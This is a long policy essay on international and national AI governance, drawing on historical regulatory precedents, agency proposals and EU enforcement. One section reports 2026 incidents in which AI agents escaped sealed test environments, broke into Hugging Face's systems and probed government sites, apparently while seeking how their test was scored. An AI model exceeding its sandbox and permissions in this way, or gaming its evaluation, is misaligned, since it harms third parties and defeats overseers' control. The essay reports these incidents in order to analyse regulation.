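In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and an annual meeting on AI governance, the Global Dialogue. The experts serve as individuals and write a yearly summary of the evidence. These summaries could give countries with little expertise of their own a common set of facts. But the panel cannot demand information from companies or test unreleased models, and its work does not cover military uses. The Global Dialogue cannot make rules, whereas the scientists advising the members of the Montreal Protocol reported to governments that could vote to tighten the treaty's limits. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

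China launched its own organisation five months later. On 16 July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). The founders include Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, with ten from Africa and twelve from Asia, according to Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026). Of the founders named in press reports, only China has companies whose models come close to the leading American ones.

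A Shanghai government summary, *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), lists the aims as cooperation, global governance and safe and fair development. It mentions no inspections, limits or penalties. The organisation's appeal lies more in practical benefits. The day after the signing, President Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses, as InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports. Eisenhower also promised nuclear technology to countries that lacked it, and that bargain eventually led to inspections of their reactors. The Shanghai organisation could develop in the same way, but only if its members, including the largest, agreed to be inspected.

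UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the organisation and said that "a handful of countries" could not govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). For the risks of frontier models, though, an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the developers. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start talks on AI; Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) gives the Chinese account. In September, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents.

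The two governments described the arrangement in slightly different terms. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The American one refers to "super intelligence" throughout, while the Chinese one refers to AI. The difference may only reflect Trump's preferred name for the technology, but a working channel needs exact definitions. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. In November Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two countries also expected to compare their methods for testing models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The channel was still under development on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop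 Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

A warning channel between the United States and China could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and shut down a Chinese hospital, China might take it for an attack, and an early call could help persuade it otherwise. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo explains that the channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. In the United States, a House draft bill from June includes a federal reporting rule, but it is not yet law.

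Such a channel has precedents. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1971 they promised to tell each other about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Both arrangements lasted because they cost little and required little trust, but neither limited anyone's weapons. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations between the two countries allow, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

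Comparing test methods could be the easiest part, since both countries gain from knowing how to detect a dangerous model, but it still carries some risk. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes political scientist Jeffrey Ding's study of American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with Russia and China. Ding found that sharing complex technology required a high degree of trust, because each side might expose secrets. A test for hacking ability, for instance, may reveal which attacks its designers know about.

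### What an AI agreement could verify

Neither the UN bodies, the Shanghai organisation nor the warning channel verifies anything yet. An agreement to limit AI would have to, and some limits would be much easier to check than others:

| What a treaty might limit | How inspectors could check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Number of advanced chips | Manufacturers' sales records and visits to data centres | Smuggling, and countries that make their own chips |
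| Computing power used to train one model | Records from the chips, and electricity use | Developers can split the work between sites, and better methods need less computing power |
| What a finished model can do | Tests by outside experts | The developer may not show them its best model, or may change the model afterwards |
| Copies of a model | No reliable method | Anyone with access to the files can copy them |

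Chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium. They are physical objects, and only a few companies can make the best ones, so inspectors could keep accounts of them much as the IAEA does for plutonium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports that Mauricio Baker, who studied nuclear verification in 2023, thinks the difficulties with AI could be reduced to a level that arms control has handled before if governments focus on hardware and develop the methods in advance. But chips give off no radiation, so a hidden data centre would be harder to detect than a hidden plutonium plant. The number of chips needed for a dangerous model will also probably fall, whereas physics fixes the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that companies make money by spreading their models widely, which nobody does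 with bomb material.

Since 2022 the United States has stopped China from buying the most advanced chips, which makes accounting for chips harder. InfoCom reports that this has practically shut the American chipmaker Nvidia out of Chinese data centres, and that Huawei is selling its own system there. Inspectors would therefore need access to Chinese chip factories as well as to the records of Western suppliers.

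The restrictions also differ from the trade measures in the Montreal Protocol, because China can't get them lifted by joining an agreement. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal is closer to the Montreal design. Member countries would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI with one another, and restrict non-members' access to chips. If only American allies could join on acceptable terms, China would probably see the plan much as Stalin saw the Baruch Plan. China would have more reason to join if inspectors could also enter American data centres and if members could buy chips.

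Even then, a country might refuse to stop while it was behind. Zaidi and Dafoe note that once a country can be sure of retaliating after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security, but nobody has identified a similar point for AI. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that a broad agreement is possible until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like.

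## Why did some regulators fail, and why did some technologies get none?

A national government can enforce its rules in a way that no international body can, but national regulators have still failed. Some ended up serving the companies they were supposed to control, and others may have held back a useful technology. Governments have also left some harmful technologies unregulated for decades, which people notice less because there is no agency to blame.

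### The Interstate Commerce Commission

In the 1870s American railways often charged more for a short trip than for a longer one on the same line. Several companies competed for traffic between big cities, but a farmer at a small station in between usually had only one railway. Large shippers such as Standard Oil also got secret refunds, called rebates.

Farmers elected members of the Grange to state office, and several midwestern states passed laws to control the railways. The National Archives' *Milestone Documents* describes the state commissions as ineffective and sometimes corrupt. The Supreme Court upheld the state laws in 1877 but reversed itself in the *Wabash* case of 1886, ruling that a state could not regulate traffic that crossed its borders. More than three-quarters of railways crossed state borders, according to Macmillan's American history textbook.

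Merchants and farmers had been pressing Congress for a federal law. Members had introduced over 150 bills in nearly twenty years, according to *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)*. Representative John Reagan of Texas wanted outright bans that anyone could enforce in court, while Senator Shelby Cullom of Illinois preferred a commission. The Act of 1887 combined the two. It banned rebates and pools (agreements between rival railways to share traffic or revenue), and restricted charging more for shorter trips than for longer ones. It also required "reasonable and just" rates and created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), whose five members served six-year terms.

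The ICC could call witnesses and demand documents, but it had to ask a court to enforce its orders, and judges often heard the evidence again. In 1897 the Supreme Court held that the ICC had no power to set rates. According to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, the railways also weakened the law through political pressure and the choice of commissioners. Between 1887 and 1905 they won 15 of the 16 ICC cases the Supreme Court decided.

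Congress then strengthened the ICC step by step, as Ballotpedia's *Interstate Commerce Act* describes. In 1893 it required air brakes and automatic couplers, which made railway work much safer, and put the ICC in charge of enforcement. In 1903 it strengthened the ban on rebates. In 1906 it let the ICC set maximum rates, and in 1910 it let the ICC suspend rate increases.

### Did the railways want to be regulated?

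In *Railroads and Regulation* (1965), the historian Gabriel Kolko argued that railway leaders were the most important supporters of federal regulation. Their pools kept collapsing because members cheated, and the leaders preferred one federal commission to dozens of hostile states. Some evidence supports Kolko. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became Attorney General, advised a railway president not to seek the ICC's abolition, because it satisfied the public and its supervision was "almost entirely nominal". The Pennsylvania Railroad helped write the 1903 law against rebates, which were costing it money.

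But the Act of 1887 banned pools, which the railways had wanted courts to enforce. The historian Edward Purcell found that businessmen were divided over the Act, and that many of its supporters were merchants who paid the railways' rates. The ICC also later acted in a way that a captured regulator would have been unlikely to. According to Albro Martin's *Enterprise Denied* (1971), it repeatedly refused rate increases after 1910 while wages and prices were rising, so the railways could not attract the investment they needed.

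Kolko was probably right that some railway leaders saw advantages in a weak federal commission, but he exaggerated their part in creating it. The ICC later became more protective of the industry. In 1920 Congress told the ICC to set rates that would give the railways a fair return, and in 1935 Congress gave it authority over trucking, which was taking the railways' business. A new trucking company then had to prove that the public needed its service, and existing companies could object.

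### Stigler's theory of capture

The economist George Stigler generalized from such cases in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), where he argued that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits it. Suppose a rule raises prices by $1 a year for each of 10 million customers and gives ten companies an extra $1 million each. Each company has enough at stake to hire a lobbyist, but no customer will travel to the capital over a dollar. Stigler thought companies would seek subsidies, fixed prices, limits on new competitors and restrictions on substitutes for their products.

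He tested this on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be lower where trucks were a greater threat to the railways, and higher where farmers owned many trucks. Trucking later supplied more evidence. Companies had been buying and selling ICC permits for large sums because the permits kept competitors out. When Congress made the industry easy to enter in 1980, the permits lost most of their value. Congress abolished the ICC at the end of 1995.

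The reforms that opened these industries are also hard for the theory to explain. Most airlines opposed deregulation, but Congress passed it in 1978. Peltzman, who published a study of drug approval in 1973, had already revised the theory in 1976. In his version, politicians also want customers' votes, so the industry gets only part of what it wants.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss argue that scholars diagnose capture too easily, often just because an industry gained from a rule. They would require evidence that the rule departs from the public interest and that the industry worked to bring this about. They also point out that companies may capture a regulator to weaken its rules, as the railways tried to do in the 1890s, and in that case abolishing the regulator would give the industry what it wants.

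### Britain's red flag law

In 1865 the British Parliament passed a law for steam engines on ordinary roads. It limited them to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. The law had some justification, because these engines weighed many tons, damaged roads and frightened horses.

The 1865 law worked badly for cars, which did not exist when it was passed. Karl Benz patented his car in 1886, and British law classed it as a road locomotive. Parliament had dropped the national requirement for a flag in 1878, but someone still had to walk in front of the vehicle. In 1896, after drivers and would-be manufacturers had campaigned against the rules, Parliament exempted light vehicles from them and allowed speeds of up to 14 miles an hour.

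The law plausibly discouraged British inventors in the 1880s and early 1890s, when French and German companies took the lead, and people often blame it for the late start of Britain's car industry. But the United States had no such national law, and its car industry also began later than France's. The damage to Britain's industry did not last. By 1913 Britain had more motor vehicles on its roads than France, and in the early 1930s it became Europe's largest car producer.

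Parliament's mistake was to let a rule for ten-ton steam engines apply to cars, which were very different vehicles. It took ten years to correct this, partly because few people in Britain owned a car and could complain.

### Did the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stop nuclear power?

Until 1975 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics doubted that one agency could do both honestly, so Congress split the commission and gave the regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's critics point out that no reactor went from application to operation under the agency until 2023, when the first of two new reactors at Georgia's Vogtle plant opened. The pair cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate.

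New safety rules are especially expensive when a plant is already under construction, because workers may have to tear out finished pipes and wait for new drawings. If a utility has borrowed $5 billion at 10 percent interest, a year's delay near the end costs it another $500 million. The NRC issued many such rules after Three Mile Island.

But utilities began cancelling reactors in 1974, before the NRC opened. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly after the oil crisis, and interest rates were high. Costs had also been rising for years. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries for a 2016 article in *Energy Policy*. Their figures allow for inflation but leave out interest:

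| Reactors | Change in construction cost per unit of capacity |
|---|---|
| United States, begun 1967–72 and finished before Three Mile Island | Nearly tripled |
| France, begun 1971–91 | Rose by 50 to 100 percent |
| Japan, begun 1980–2007 | Roughly flat |
| South Korea, begun 1971–2008 | Fell by about half |

The Atomic Energy Commission had approved construction of all the American reactors in this table, so the NRC did not start the rise in costs. Regulation might still have started it, because the Commission was also tightening its rules. Japan and South Korea had regulators too, but they repeatedly built similar designs with the same few companies. Jonathan Koomey and two colleagues objected that leaving interest out of the cost figures hides the cost of delays, and that nobody had independently audited the South Korean figures. The South Korean case is less certain than the American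 one.

In 2020 a team from MIT examined the cost of building nuclear plants in the United States. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as engineering and supervision. The cost of the thick building around the reactor more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of this. Workers also got much less done per hour. Some of the engineers and supervisors were presumably there because of the rules, so the study cannot fully separate the effects of regulation from those of bad management.

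The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission probably made American reactors more expensive, but it is unlikely to have stopped nuclear building by itself. Recent reactors in Finland and France each finished more than ten years late under their own regulators. A utility with a standard design, experienced builders and growing demand could have absorbed much of the extra cost.

The critics' stronger complaint is about what the NRC was told to consider. Utilities that gave up on reactors often burned coal instead, and coal smoke kills people every year even when plants run normally. The NRC had no duty to count those deaths, just as nobody counted the patients who went without a delayed drug. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to regulate without unnecessarily limiting nuclear power.

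### Fifty years of leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped petrol from exploding too early in an engine. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. In October 1924 five workers who made the compound at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey died, and more than 30 others went to hospital, some hallucinating. Several cities and states banned leaded petrol, and its producer suspended sales.

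The US Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, called a conference on leaded petrol in May 1925. The physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead poisoning from car exhaust would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. Cumming appointed seven experts, who had about seven months to investigate. They examined 252 people in Ohio, including drivers and garage workers, and found no clear cases of poisoning from the petrol. In January 1926 they reported "no good grounds" for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might prove harmful and urged the government to keep studying the question.

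The government did not follow this up. For the next four decades, most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory depended on money from the lead and car industries. Kehoe maintained that some lead in the body was natural and harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had been measuring lead to date the Earth, argued that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount.

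The deaths in New Jersey were a focusing event, but they drew attention to the danger inside the factories. Once companies had made the factories safer, the case for a ban looked weaker, although the harm to children near busy roads had barely begun. The Surgeon General also had no power to ban a fuel or to make its producer prove that it was safe. Under a rule like the 1938 drug law, the experts' uncertainty would have counted against leaded petrol instead of in its favour.

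The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which opened in 1970, ordered the first cuts to lead in petrol in 1973. By then the car industry's interests had changed, because lead ruined the catalytic converters it needed to meet new limits on exhaust. The average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37 percent between 1976 and 1980. Leaded petrol for road vehicles became illegal in 1996.

### Internet privacy and "regulatory debt"

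American privacy law also began with an early warning. In 1965 officials proposed combining federal records in one database, but the proposal failed because Congress heard so much alarm about it. In 1973 a government committee recommended that nobody keep secret databases, that people be able to see and correct their own records, and that organisations use data only for the purpose they collected it for. The Privacy Act of 1974 applied these principles to federal agencies but not to companies.

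Ramzanali and Lenhart blame this gap on a growing distrust of regulation in both parties. Congress then passed narrow laws, often after a scandal. In 1988, for example, it protected video rental records after a reporter obtained those of a Supreme Court nominee. When internet companies began collecting data in the 1990s, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to rely mainly on an old power to stop "unfair or deceptive" practices. The FTC could usually fine a company only for breaking an earlier settlement. Facebook settled with the FTC over privacy in 2012. In 2019, when it had more than two billion users, it paid $5 billion for violating that settlement.

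They call the result "regulatory debt", after "technical debt", programmers' term for shortcuts that make software harder to change later. A government takes it on when it stretches old laws to cover a new industry instead of writing suitable ones. AI companies now train models on personal data that no general federal law protects. Ramzanali worked in President Biden's science office, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Asad Ramzanali*, and the argument reflects a view of deregulation common among Democrats. The metaphor also fits only if Congress would have written good laws the first time. A detailed internet law from 1995 might have needed as much repair as the red flag law did.

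Others think light rules helped American internet companies do so well. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, credits the policies of the mid-1990s with making American companies leaders in almost every part of the online market, and wants the same approach for AI. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that in technology policy "the instinct to legislate outruns its justification". Some evidence from Europe supports this view. A 2022 study by Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the European Union's general privacy law took effect in 2018, and that the number of new apps fell by half.

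Many of those apps may have been worthless or intrusive, but the fall in new ones suggests real harm. It is less clear that American companies succeeded because they had no privacy law, since they also had a large single market and plentiful venture capital. Regulation also helped the internet. From 1968 the Federal Communications Commission forced telephone companies to let customers connect other firms' equipment, which later included modems.

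AEI's *How Tech Regulatory Approaches Have Changed and Not for the Better* recommends "minimally viable regulation", in which the government starts with a few simple rules and adjusts them as it learns. It lists privacy among the core tasks the government limited itself to while the internet grew. But Congress never passed a general privacy law, even after the FTC asked for one in 2000. In 2022 a House committee approved a privacy bill 53 to 2, but it died, partly because members disagreed about whether it should override state laws. Starting with a few rules is reasonable only if somebody can adjust them later, which is a good argument for a standing agency with limited powers.

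### Proposals for an American AI agency

Several people want Congress to create an agency for AI. Blair Levin, a former chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission, thinks existing agencies are too broad for the job. In Broadband Breakfast's *New Expert Agency May Be Necessary to Regulate Digital Economy, Say Panelists* (2026), Levin calls the government "dumb and stupid when it comes to AI". Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new agency to handle competition and data protection as well as safety tests, and Sanders and Casar want a cabinet department.

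In September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced plans for a licensing agency. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan 2026) relays a summary that Khanna gave to CNBC. The same month, Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who oversaw the review of federal regulations under President Obama, set out a more tentative design in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026).

| | Khanna's planned bill | Sunstein's commission |
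|---|---|---|
| Licences | Required for training and for deployment | Undecided |
| Information | Independent auditors inside every frontier lab report to the agency | Companies file regular reports, and the commission can investigate |
| Urgent dangers | A ban on models that improve themselves, until safeguards exist and the agency approves | Emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats |
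| Penalties | Criminal penalties for staff who disable safeguards | Civil penalties, which courts can review |
| Costs | Companies must carry extensive liability insurance | Rules generally weigh costs against benefits; companies might fund the commission |

Both plans would give the AI agency its own information about the industry it oversees, which the Surgeon General lacked after 1926. The agency would learn more from Khanna's auditors than from Sunstein's reports, because companies would write those reports themselves. Khanna says the bill draws on talks with safety non-profits rather than requests from AI executives. That reduces the risk that the industry will write the law, though it could still influence the agency later.

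The main risk of capture is in licensing. To avoid repeating the ICC's experience with trucking permits, AI licences should depend only on safety, and rivals should have no right to object to them.

Khanna's ban on self-improving models has some of the weaknesses of the red flag law. Companies already use AI to write much of the code for new AI, so the ban would depend on a definition that could soon be out of date. An agency could revise the definition faster than Congress could, if the law allowed it. Sunstein's requirement to weigh costs and benefits would help prevent excessive caution, but it could also delay rules about dangers that nobody can yet measure, as happened with lead.

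Leading Republicans reject binding rules. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson hoped any guardrails would be voluntary and considered Congress "obviously less qualified" than the people building AI. He is probably right that Congress knows less about AI, but legislators set up expert agencies because they don't know enough to write detailed rules themselves.

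### An agency without independence

The ICC was the model for later agencies whose members the president could dismiss only for a reason such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court ended that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter* by overruling a 1935 precedent. The case concerned an FTC commissioner whom President Trump had fired without cause. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the FTC exercises executive power and "must therefore be controlled by the Chief Executive", as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) reports. The court upheld the Federal Reserve's independence the same day, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026).

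Sunstein would prefer an independent AI commission but thinks it unlikely that Congress can still create one. An agency that licenses and fines companies looks much more like the FTC than a central bank. As a fallback, he suggests the president could publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause. Nobody could enforce the promise, but breaking it would attract attention.

Some of the more effective American regulators were never independent of the president, so losing independence matters less than it may seem. The president could always dismiss the head of the EPA, for example, which got lead out of petrol. The ICC was independent, but it was weak for twenty years because courts would not let it use powers that Congress had not clearly given it. Courts have again become less willing to read broad powers into vague laws, so a law creating an AI agency should state plainly whether the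 agency can suspend a model. Sunstein makes a similar point about emergency orders.

Presidential control is still a serious problem for AI, since a president could order the agency to spare a friendly company or punish a critical one. In 1982 the Reagan administration considered relaxing the limits on lead in petrol to help refiners. Doctors and local officials protested, citing a federal health survey which showed that lead in Americans' blood had fallen along with lead in petrol. The EPA tightened the limits instead. A president would find it harder to use an AI agency to favour or punish companies if the law required the agency to publish its test results, with secret details removed, before the White House could decide how to respond.

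## How long did earlier responses take, and how does AI compare?

Leaded petrol was sold in the United States for fifty years before a federal agency ordered cuts to its lead content. National safety rules for railways and cars took even longer, while nuclear power had a regulator before the first commercial plant opened. The institutional lag is the time between a technology's first commercial use and the first effective institution that governs it. Measuring it takes more than one date, because a country may pass a safety law long before anyone can enforce it.

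| Technology | First commercial use | First national safety law | First standing body that could enforce it | Years to law | Years to body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, US | 1807 | 1838 | 1852, federal inspectors | 31 | 45 |
| Railways, Britain | 1825 | 1840 | 1840, Board of Trade inspectors | 15 | 15 |
| Railways, US | 1830 | 1893 | 1893, Interstate Commerce Commission | 63 | 63 |
| Cars, US | 1896 | 1966 | 1966, National Traffic Safety Agency | 70 | 70 |
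| Aircraft, US | 1914 | 1926 | 1926, Department of Commerce | 12 | 12 |
| Nuclear power, US | 1957 | 1954 | 1954, Atomic Energy Commission | −3 | −3 |
| AI, European Union | 2022 | 2024 | 2026, the European Commission's AI Office | 2 | 4 |
| AI, US | 2022 | None yet | None yet | Over 4 | Over 4 |

Several of these dates are debatable. British inspectors could visit new railways from 1840, but they gained the power to delay a railway's opening only in 1842. The Interstate Commerce Commission dates from 1887, but Congress gave it no safety law to enforce until 1893. American states licensed drivers and set speed limits decades before 1966, and Congress passed narrow laws on brake fluid and seat belts in the early 1960s. The airline of 1914 flew across Tampa Bay for four months and then closed, so one could reasonably measure aviation's lag from the 1920s, which would leave almost none.

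The two shortest lags before AI had unusual causes. Nuclear power grew out of a government weapons programme, and companies could not own reactors until 1954, when Congress allowed it but required a licence. Aviation companies asked for regulation, whereas carmakers did not, and about 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads by 1966. Four years after ChatGPT's release, Congress has not passed a safety law for frontier AI, but that is not a long lag by the standards of this table.

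### When did AI begin?

For steamboats the arithmetic is simple:

$$1838 - 1807 = 31 \text{ years to the law}, \qquad 1852 - 1807 = 45 \text{ years to the inspectors}$$

So for 14 years the country had a law but no standing body to enforce it. Even in this case, the response time depends on the start date chosen. John Fitch ran a commercially unsuccessful steamboat service on the Delaware River in 1790, and counting from then would add 17 years.

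The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, 20 months after ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. The Commission could enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, 44 months after ChatGPT's release. Legislators had written the 24-month wait between entry into force and enforcement into the Act.

An earlier start changes the result completely:

| Starting point for AI | To the EU's AI Act | To EU enforcement | US wait by December 2026 |
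|---|---|---|---|
| 1980: the computer maker DEC begins using XCON, a program that configures customers' orders | 44 years | 46 years | 46 years |
| June 2020: OpenAI offers other companies access to its GPT-3 language model | 4 years 2 months | 6 years 2 months | 6½ years |
| November 2022: ChatGPT | 1 year 8 months | 3 years 8 months | 4 years |

For frontier AI, it makes more sense to start counting in 2020 or 2022, and the difference between those dates is small by historical standards. Starting in 1980, with XCON, would make governments look slower, with a lag longer than the steamboat's. But XCON followed rules that people had typed in, and it had about as much in common with a frontier model as a ten-ton road engine had with a car.

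The measured response time also depends on the end date chosen. China's rules for public chatbots took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release, and an existing regulator enforced them. The rules dealt largely with what chatbots may tell the public, so whether they count as a safety law depends on how one defines safety.

### What is in force and what is only proposed

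| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU duties for developers of general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and medical devices | Passed, but postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's frontier AI law | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Passed, takes effect in January 2027 |
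| Illinois's frontier AI law | Passed, with audits still to come |
| FRONTIER Act | A bill in the House, under revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A bill in a House committee |

The European rules are the strongest in force. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce the risks those models pose to society at large. The Commission can demand information and access to a model, order safety measures, fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, or have a model withdrawn from the market.

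The EU AI Office has few staff for this work. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office had 145 staff in July, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more. A report by the non-profit Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

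In July 2026 the EU also amended the Act. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the amendment postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that this ban took effect on 2 December. That was a little over four months after the amendment. People already understood this harm, so Collingridge's problem of early ignorance hardly arose.

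American states have moved faster than Congress. California requires large developers to publish plans for preventing catastrophes, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. An Illinois bill added a yearly outside audit and covered developers with revenues above $500 million, according to CBS News' *Illinois Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence*. One of the bill's backers estimated that California, New York and Illinois together make up 40 percent of the American AI market.

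In December 2025, President Trump tried to discourage such laws with an executive order that threatened to sue states and withhold broadband money. By June 2026 his administration had apparently not carried out either threat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026). But the pressure may still have worked. Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counted 29 states that had passed AI laws by 1 July, down from 39 by the same date in 2025. In Utah, a Republican's frontier AI bill passed a House committee without opposition, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

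### The incidents of summer 2026

On 9 July, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, an AI agent escaped its isolated test environment and reached the internet. OpenAI's agents then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, and that other customer models and datasets were unaffected. More than 700 agents took part, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

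Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Hardwareluxx says they were looking for the answers to their test, but METR investigated and concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. The test environments were supposed to be sealed but were misconfigured. In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models after disclosing that its agents had probed American government sites, the Associated Press reported.

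According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the incidents the leading companies had disclosed by early November did not cause widespread deaths or damage above $1 billion. They resemble aviation's near misses more than the sinking of the *Sultana*, so the important question is what regulators learned from them.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it got its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters that companies had submitted reports, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes seemed unaware of what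 their agents were doing, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. So four months after the Hugging Face breach, a regulator with legal powers was still asking how many incidents there had been. In October Hardwareluxx reported that the regulator had found no violations and imposed no fines.

The Commission may also lack authority over the incidents. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and lawyers quoted by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, think this exemption covers them. A Commission official said the Act can apply once a model escapes from a test and affects the European market. This reading seems more sensible, since a test that breaks into another company has gone beyond testing. But no court has decided the question, and the official's view is convenient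 for the Commission.

### The bills that followed

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. The bill would require developers to report serious incidents within 15 days and to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and developers that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

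This bill might not have covered the breach either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that a company offers to others, whereas OpenAI had not released the model involved. Both the EU and the bill's sponsors tied their rules to a system's entry into the market, as drug laws do, which is too late for a model that can reach the internet during testing.

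The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day, handles this better. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a developer's internal use of a dangerous model as well as its release. It would also require risk plans, incident reports and independent audits for developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The bill's main difficulty is preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. As introduced, the bill would have barred states from adding their own requirements for audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. On 19 November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would allow stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by the start of December,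 according to Lau and colleagues, and she may go ahead without him.

Other bills have also stalled. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that three competing Senate proposals had no date for a vote. Members of Congress proposed bills within two weeks of the breach, but Congress has not yet passed a law in response.

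### How fast is AI changing?

Four years may be a short time for a legislature and a long time for a technology. METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure of how quickly AI systems are improving. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve for each model:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

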